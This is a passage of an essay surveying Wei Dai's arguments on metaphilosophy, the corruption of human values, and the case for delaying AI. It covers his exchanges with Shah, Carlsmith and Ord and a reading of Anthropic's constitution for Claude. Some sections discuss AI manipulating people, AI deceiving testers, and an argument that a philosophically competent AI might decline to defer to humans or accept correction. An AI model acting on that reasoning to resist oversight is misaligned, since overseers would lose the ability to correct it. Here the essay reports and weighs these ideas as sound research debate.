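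Another commenter asked whether a merely "pretty good" future required so much philosophy. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of getting lucky, but did not think people trying to reduce existential risk should rely on luck. His argument is therefore a good reason to do more work on philosophy, but it does not prove that the future will go badly without it.

### What philosophy is and how to teach it

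In the second post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai described philosophy as what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering. Such questions often come from new situations, so philosophy is also a way of handling distributional shift. A person who wonders whether insects matter morally can notice that the question is strange and feel confused, whereas a machine-learning system tends to extrapolate more or less at random.

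Philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is painfully slow. People have therefore used it to find faster methods, such as science, instead of settling each scientific question by philosophical argument. Dai hoped metaphilosophy could help find a faster way to do philosophy itself.

He also thought that philosophical debate might have no natural end. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, much as a solution to a problem in NP can be checked once found, but perhaps no fixed number of arguments and replies is enough to settle a philosophical one. Dai compared philosophy to a machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can change its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right, but nobody watching can know whether the current answer is the last one.

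If this slow process is the only way to answer such questions, one option is to protect it, either by stopping technological progress or by having AIs take their goals from simulated humans in a safe environment. Another is to copy it with machine learning. To show why copying is hard, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

1. People propose new ideas and arguments.
2. They evaluate the arguments they already have.
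3. What they have considered changes something hidden in their minds, and this affects how they propose and evaluate arguments later.

A machine might learn to imitate the evaluation, and designers could then have it search for the highest-scoring arguments. But there is little training data on how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden changes. Dai could not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out these two parts would be safe, especially in the long run.

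Dai preferred a "white-box" solution, in which people understand the reasoning itself and don't just imitate its results. They would work out what doing philosophy involves and teach an AI to do it, so that the AI could find out what is good on its own instead of being told. Shah was doubtful because thousands of years of work on what is good had produced so little agreement. Dai answered that people had put much less effort into understanding philosophy itself, so there was a reasonable chance of progress. He added that this might be the only way to solve the human safety problem fully.

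One commenter expected metaphilosophy to be solved late, because anyone who knows that some computation would solve a philosophical problem must already understand a lot about that problem. Dai replied that a class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For instance, someone who programs an AI with a good decision theory may understand little about the complicated decisions it makes. His reply shows that the plan is possible, but he had no such theory for philosophy. He wrote that he did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before human-level AI arrived. He still thought a serious attempt was worthwhile, partly because failure would be evidence that the problem was hard, and he needed such evidence to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress.

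### Whether there is a correct way to do philosophy

By 2023 Dai had made little progress on metaphilosophy on his own. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he asked why almost nobody else was working on it. Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, replied that there may be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no right preferences. He suggested that people might just be making things up from their prior beliefs and surroundings.

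Dai said this was "definitely a possibility" and that he wished more people were studying it. Another commenter argued that it would make the work more urgent, because if there is no right way of reasoning for an AI to discover, people have to decide which ways they endorse before they hand decisions to something smarter. Leahy thought this position was reasonable, but that buying time through regulation was more important.

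The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, took the possibility seriously in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He wrote of "human-like" philosophy because the right way to extend a concept to new cases may depend on contingent facts about humans. For example, when people ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, there may be no single correct way to extend their existing moral practices. They may still want an AI to extend those practices the way they would.

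Dai replied that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Designers would apparently have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, or have AI reproduce or somehow combine all the world's traditions. He found none of these options acceptable. Carlsmith treats the choice as another version of the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve.

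The white-box plan may work better for some parts of philosophy than for others. In his 2010 post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai wrote that some mistakes about probability and decision-making seem to be mistakes for any mind, while objective truth in ethics either doesn't exist or is much harder to find. Even decision theory is contested, though. As evidence that people often can't recognize good philosophy, Dai pointed out that many professional philosophers "two-box" in Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. Two-boxers take both the box and the visible prize because the box's contents are already fixed, and they could just as well cite Dai's view as an example of bad philosophy.

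### Whether aligned assistants could do the work later

Shah thought that people could wait to work on metaphilosophy, because an overseer with a corrigible AI could work on it with the AI's help, and the work should be easier then. Dai replied, under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He argued that if people have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI will speed up technology but probably won't help much with metaphilosophy. Shah objected that if the problem is too hard for AI, that is no reason to work on it now. If people just haven't tried, he saw no reason why an AI couldn't help.

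They also disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Shah thought AI might narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so leave more room for improvement. Dai answered that technology has far more written material for AI to learn from, and experiments that reveal mistakes, so developers can push AI much harder there without it going "off the rails". He also expected companies to invest more in technical ability because customers would pay for it. Shah remained optimistic but admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism, and he removed the optimistic statement from his newsletter.

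Delay is also a problem if values become corrupted in the meantime. Dai thought that a corrigible AI which later switched to the hybrid approach probably wouldn't undo corruption that had already happened. He wrote that an AI built on that approach from the start might undo it once it was powerful enough, perhaps by superhuman persuasion. The people it persuaded might see no difference between this and the manipulation it was meant to repair.

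Whether AIs will become good at philosophy anyway depends partly on why humans did. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai considered three explanations: almost any mind can do philosophy, evolution produced the ability as a side effect, or humans were lucky. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog favours the side-effect explanation in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, and thinks superintelligent AI might get the ability the same way. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. The essay also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on the rest. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could fail if philosophy depends on starting with the right intuitions,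 since good reasoning may only make wrong intuitions more consistent.

Dai mainly doubted whether anyone could tell good philosophy from bad. Under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that a language model might learn to do good philosophy from its first round of training and then lose the ability when developers train it to please users, and that even if it kept the ability, users might not know how to ask for it. In another discussion, a philosopher suggested that corrigible assistants could map every position with all its objections and replies. Dai answered that such a map grows exponentially, and that philosophers who have read the same arguments already reach different conclusions.

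Carlsmith sides mostly with Shah. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well but don't have to solve these questions now, or even know how they would. Developers can first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and then use them to work on the harder problems. But he makes an exception for manipulation. The advanced AIs that help with this research will be able to manipulate the researchers, so they need a sound idea of what counts as manipulation from the beginning. This concedes a good part of Dai's case, because at least one hard philosophical problem can't be left for AI assistants to solve later.

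In his reply to Carlsmith's essay, Dai asked what would happen if AIs became better than humans at most things but remained worse at philosophy. He thought it would probably be too late to pause by then. He later saw one narrow way out, which was for the AIs themselves to realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is a reason to stop. He expected them to lack that judgement by default too, though he thought this might be somewhat easier to fix.

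## Dai's later lists of human flaws and the case for delay, 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 post "The Main Sources of AI Risk?", Dai listed 26 sources of existential risk from AI, only a few of which were human safety problems. He hoped that avoiding all 26 would remove most of the danger. Intentional and unintentional corruption of human values each had an entry. So did premature lock-in, which means permanently fixing people's current idea of what is good into an AI's goals. Two more entries concerned AIs that stay under human control. These AIs might end up with wrong values by doing too little to protect their users' philosophical reasoning, or they might cause ethical disasters before people had matured morally. Dai also listed AI that speeds up dangerous technologies more than the wisdom to use them.

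In nearly all these cases, AI puts people under some new pressure and they cope badly. By 2021 Dai thought the way people form moral views in ordinary life was also flawed.

### Morality as a status game

The next two posts on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page, after the two from December 2018, are "Morality is Scary", from 2 December 2021, and a follow-up from April 2022. In the first, Dai worried that alignment researchers assumed everyone was like them, aware of being confused about morality and willing to reason their way out. He thought this described only a small minority. He believed that for most people, morality works as the writer Will Storr describes it in *The Status Game*. People gain standing in their group by displaying its values, so they compete to display them more strongly. A value that the group rewarded more or less by accident can then grow into something frightening.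 One of Storr's examples is the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes. Readers of *The Guardian* voted her Woman of the Millennium, but she also wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children.

Storr mentions a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This suggests that donors like to get credit, but a donor who wants credit may still have chosen a good cause. The large differences in morals between cultures and periods are better evidence for Dai, though they don't show that competition for status is the reason.

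If Dai is right, the problem is worse than he described in 2018, because status games can distort values even in familiar surroundings. He also proposed in 2018 that AI assist moral reflection, but this does little for people who don't want to reflect. Someone whose status depends on moral certainty may well ask an AI to defend that certainty. Dai wrote that part of him was more scared of many futures with aligned AI than of one in which AI simply wipes out life.

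A commenter replied that moral philosophers play the same game in a group that awards status differently. Dai agreed, and worried about what would happen once everyone played it with AI advisers. The commenter was less alarmed, because AI could at least give each person a private utopia, as isolated from others as they liked. Dai pointed out that some people might fill their utopias with simulated enemies to punish or low-status people to dominate. The commenter admitted this could be bad but still preferred it to extinction.

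The underlying disagreement was about what values are. The commenter thought that people's real values are largely genetic and hardly change, and that the morals they profess are moves in a social game. If so, status games distort what people say much more than what they want, and an AI that could tell the difference might serve them well. Dai asked why anyone should believe this. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that talking about status is usually bad for one's own status, so people ignore this side of morality. He thought this might be unfixable "regardless of other technical and philosophical advances".

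### Whether human errors correct themselves

Dai presented the 2022 post, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, as a follow-up to "Morality is Scary" and the December 2018 paragraph. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process always ends up in the same place, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs into the same lake. Christiano had argued that corrigible AI has a broad basin, because an AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer wants that idea to improve, so it helps to correct its own errors. In his view, designers therefore only need to get close to the target.

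Dai replied by treating the overseer and the AI as a single agent. If people can be wrong about their own values, this combined agent starts with a distorted version of the overseer's values, and even a perfectly corrigible AI does nothing to remove the overseer's share of the error. An overseer might, for example, give too much weight to a contemporary ideology. They might also have bad preferences about how their views should change, such as refusing to hear opposing arguments or choosing advisers who agree with them. These errors are harder to remove because they keep the overseer from hearing reasons to change.

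Calling a corrigible AI safe therefore assumes that human values also have a broad basin of attraction. If they do, designers could also get close enough by other methods, such as having an AI learn human values directly, and corrigibility would lose much of the advantage Christiano saw in it. Dai asked how anyone could find out whether the basin exists, and how sure of it AI builders must be to meet their moral obligations.

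One commenter guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful enough, since an AI that thinks about values roughly as humans do could look for mistakes in its own reasoning and might remove them faster than it made new ones. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful when, by his generous estimate, three people worked full-time on the relevant questions. Another commenter said that corrigibility is meant to keep wrong values from being locked in, whereas an AI that learns values may lock in its best guess. Dai answered that a corrigible AI can also lock in wrong values if its overseer doesn't want to change. He added that designers could at least inspect what a value-learning AI had learned about people's willingness to change, and might notice the danger.

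A third commenter described a feedback loop in which the AI helps shape the society where the next generation grows up, and that generation then corrects the AI. Everyone alive might approve of each step, yet the sequence could end somewhere people today would rightly reject. As a test, the commenter suggested that a change has damaged people if they could no longer survive as hunter-gatherers. This would rule out people spending their lives stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains, but a society of healthy fanatics would pass, so the test doesn't help much with the errors Dai had in mind.

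### Problems that decision-makers can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, from early November 2025, Dai sorted safety problems by how well company leaders and policymakers understand them. Both groups are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, because they can recognize it, but they may well deploy one despite an illegible problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

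Dai concluded that work on legible problems can do harm. Suppose that leaders will release a powerful AI as soon as it stops deceiving its testers, and that they have never heard of value corruption. If researchers fix the deception a year sooner, the release comes a year sooner, and anyone working on value corruption has a year less. Dai thought that making a problem legible was almost as good as solving it, and did not have this drawback.

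This assumes that leaders will wait for solutions to the problems they do understand. One commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with the company's chatbot Grok. If leaders ignore legible problems too, solving them won't bring deployment forward much, and making more problems legible won't delay it. Dai also knew of a counterargument from Christiano, that researchers may need to solve some legible problems before they can solve the less legible ones.

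On 9 November Dai followed this with "Problems I've Tried to Legibilize", a list of his work over many years. One of its four main headings, human-AI safety, covers conflicts between people's values, the frightening results of moral status games, and values such as status that one person can satisfy only at another's expense. The last entry is distributional shift, where Dai put his two problems from December 2018, AI-granted power and manipulation by AI. He now allowed that power might reveal a person's true nature instead of corrupting it, which is closer to what psychologists have found. But that possibility doesn't really belong under distributional shift, because people whose bad values show in a new situation already had those values.

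The list was so long that Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining all of it to the people who matter. One remaining hope was that future AI advisers would understand these problems, if they were good enough at philosophy.

He gave a reason to doubt even this in "A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence". Nobody has settled what values are, so a philosophically competent human or AI should be uncertain about it. Some plausible answers imply that an AI should not always defer to humans. If there is an objective morality, the AI should arguably follow it when it conflicts with deferring to humans. If someone's real values are what they would hold after good reflection, the AI may have real values of its own that differ from anyone else's. A philosophically competent AI therefore can't be completely sure that it ought to serve human values. Accepting correction is also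 hard to justify when the AI knows that the people correcting it are wrong about important matters.

Dai feared that alignment training would deal with such doubts by damaging the AI's reasoning. The AI might become dogmatically certain that there is no objective morality, profess uncertainty but never apply it to its own values, or hide its doubts. A commenter suggested avoiding the conflict by having one system do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, while others just follow instructions. Dai's argument leaves out a reason for deference. An AI that is unsure about values should also be unsure about its own, so it may have good grounds to accept an outside check.

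### The Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published on 24 July 2026, Dai drew the practical conclusion. He wrote that humans "can't safely serve as builders, overseers, or alignment targets for powerful AIs", and wanted a name for the long process of repair that should come first. "AI pause" doesn't express what the pause is for. "Long Reflection" seemed to him to imply that people mainly need more time to think. He listed eight flaws:

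1. Humans have no workable moral framework, since all the main ethical theories have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
3. They don't realize how bad they are at these things. Dai's examples include FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, and the early years of MIRI, a research institute that hoped to build a friendly AI itself.
4. Their morality is in practice a status game that mostly discourages careful philosophy and strategy.
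5. They care a great deal about power and status, and hardly anyone discusses this openly when planning for the long-term future.
6. They are easy to manipulate with flattery, plausible philosophical arguments, infatuation, hero worship or spirituality, and can go astray in these ways without anyone manipulating them.
7. They don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know how to fix many of these flaws even in principle.
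8. They don't see how flawed they are or how the problems interlock, so they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as a corrigible AI or the right people winning the AI race.

This list counts against both of the remedies Dai had proposed in 2018 for AI design. The people designing an AI to be safe from the ground up would have the first three flaws, and people who don't understand philosophy can't easily tell whether an assistant is improving their philosophy. Dai chose flaws that seemed hard to fix "even with AI assistance or intelligence enhancement". He had already mentioned stopping AI development as a last resort in 2018, so the change is partly one of emphasis. But he had hoped then that people could reduce their flaws by designing AI well, and he now wanted them to fix the flaws before building anything very powerful.

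In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that some risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Defending against AI manipulation, for instance, may require solving metaphilosophy, and related fields have made slow progress. One commenter objected that people may only need particular kinds of progress by particular deadlines, not a complete solution. Another wondered why decades would be enough for problems that people have failed to solve for centuries.

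Dai's main reason for hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long period. That progress may continue if people preserve the conditions that made it possible and give nobody the power to derail it permanently. This is thin support for such a large plan, and Dai himself said the process might fail. One commenter argued that the progress is not mysterious, because technology has made it easier to behave decently and to watch public figures, while the treatment of animals shows how little people themselves have changed. If that is right, progress depends on incentives and may not continue just because people have more time.

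Another commenter proposed an easier goal of making sure no mistake becomes irreversible and relying on ordinary trial and error to fix the rest. Dai's hope also depends on avoiding irreversible mistakes, so the two plans are similar. They differ mainly on whether people with the flaws Dai lists could recognize such a mistake in time.

### The exchange with Toby Ord

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote about the Long Reflection in his book *The Precipice*, replied that he agreed with Dai too much to see their ideas as alternatives. He thought Dai had described what people would have to fix during a Long Reflection. Ord would add scientific work on what humanity can achieve and what the trade-offs are. But he wasn't fully convinced, and said he was unsure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy.

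They disagreed about the order of the steps. Ord wanted humanity to protect itself from existential risks first and reflect afterwards. Dai thought humanity couldn't be secure until the correction was mostly finished, because flawed people might lock in a wrong course or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord kept his order, comparing it to putting out fires and building fire defences before stopping to think. He expected the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, but conceded that his two stages were a simplification. He was also wary of giving the process a formal structure, because that might make it more likely to get stuck.

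Ord's optimism rests on three thousand years of moral progress, often in very hard conditions. That record is encouraging about slow traps, but it contains nothing like an AI that can search for persuasive arguments. Ord's plan doesn't include such an AI during the Long Reflection either. When Dai asked whether the Long Reflection would come before or after superintelligence, Ord said before, and believed that MacAskill had meant the same. People would use narrower, safer tools, such as theorem provers, and put off radical steps until they understood the risks. Ord thought this should ideally take thousands of years. In 2019 Dai had described the Long Reflection as coming after AI, so the two are now closer on this point than Dai might have expected.

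### Three objections from one critic

One commenter made three objections to the list. The first was that morality is not a research problem. Groups with rules such as "don't kill members of your own tribe" survived, and philosophers later tried to summarize those rules in general theories. The commenter argued that the theories fit badly because there was never a true answer to find. The commenter admitted that this history leaves some philosophical questions open, and wanted Dai to list the ones that people must answer before they do anything irreversible. That request is fair, but an account of where moral rules came from doesn't tell anyone how to treat simulated minds, which is the kind of question Dai worries about.

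The second objection was that status seeking is useful. It motivates most people, and a society that gave its highest honours to philosophers might achieve little. People also defer to institutions partly because of their status, and institutions might collapse without that deference. But Dai had not proposed abolishing status. In a footnote he asked why altruists don't discuss how to use people's desire for status to do more good, and he acknowledged that discussing this openly might make people less altruistic.

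The last objection was that coordination is the real obstacle. People can't contain dangerous technologies or carry out a Long Self-Correction unless they can agree on a plan and stick to it for a long time, and climate change shows how bad they are at this. Dai had left coordination off his list because he was focusing on flaws that look hard to fix even with AI or greater intelligence. This reason doesn't answer the objection, because a long delay requires coordination at the start, before any of the flaws have been fixed.

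### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Meanwhile, companies are building AI with the overseers they have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic published the document on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. On the document's web page, the company calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. Carlsmith, whose debate with Dai about philosophy came up earlier, is one of the two lead authors, but that doesn't show that Dai influenced the text.

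Several passages by Askell and colleagues bear on Dai's concerns, including one on power. They observe that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. They ask Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. They say Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable, and its holders act openly. If Claude becomes convinced that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

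This addresses the danger of a coup but not Dai's worry about power that outpaces moral development, because someone can acquire that much power fairly and openly. Askell and colleagues also accept that legitimate governments may need dangerously powerful capabilities, and say they have no full solution.

They also want to protect users' independent judgement. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they would not "endorse on reflection", and it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The reflection standard is very close to the one in Dai's definition of value corruption and has the same weakness, because Claude has to guess what a person would think after reflection, and its own conversations may change the answer. The rules for businesses also leave some room for one-sided persuasion, since a company can turn off Claude's usual balance on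 controversial topics, for example to help people practise debating.

Askell and colleagues rank "broad safety" above ethics for now. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it must not undermine legitimate attempts to stop or correct it, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Their reason is that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude might have bad values without knowing it. This partly answers Dai's question about why a competent AI should defer to incompetent humans, because it holds even if the humans are not especially wise. But Claude's deference doesn't protect anyone if the humans correct it in the wrong direction. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make that difficult.

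Dai's case for delay conflicts most directly with Anthropic's plans. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude models might soon "compress decades of scientific progress into just a few years", while Dai has warned since 2018 about technology advancing faster than wisdom. They call Anthropic's strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Dai would count this as the eighth flaw he lists, the belief that things will go well if the right people win.
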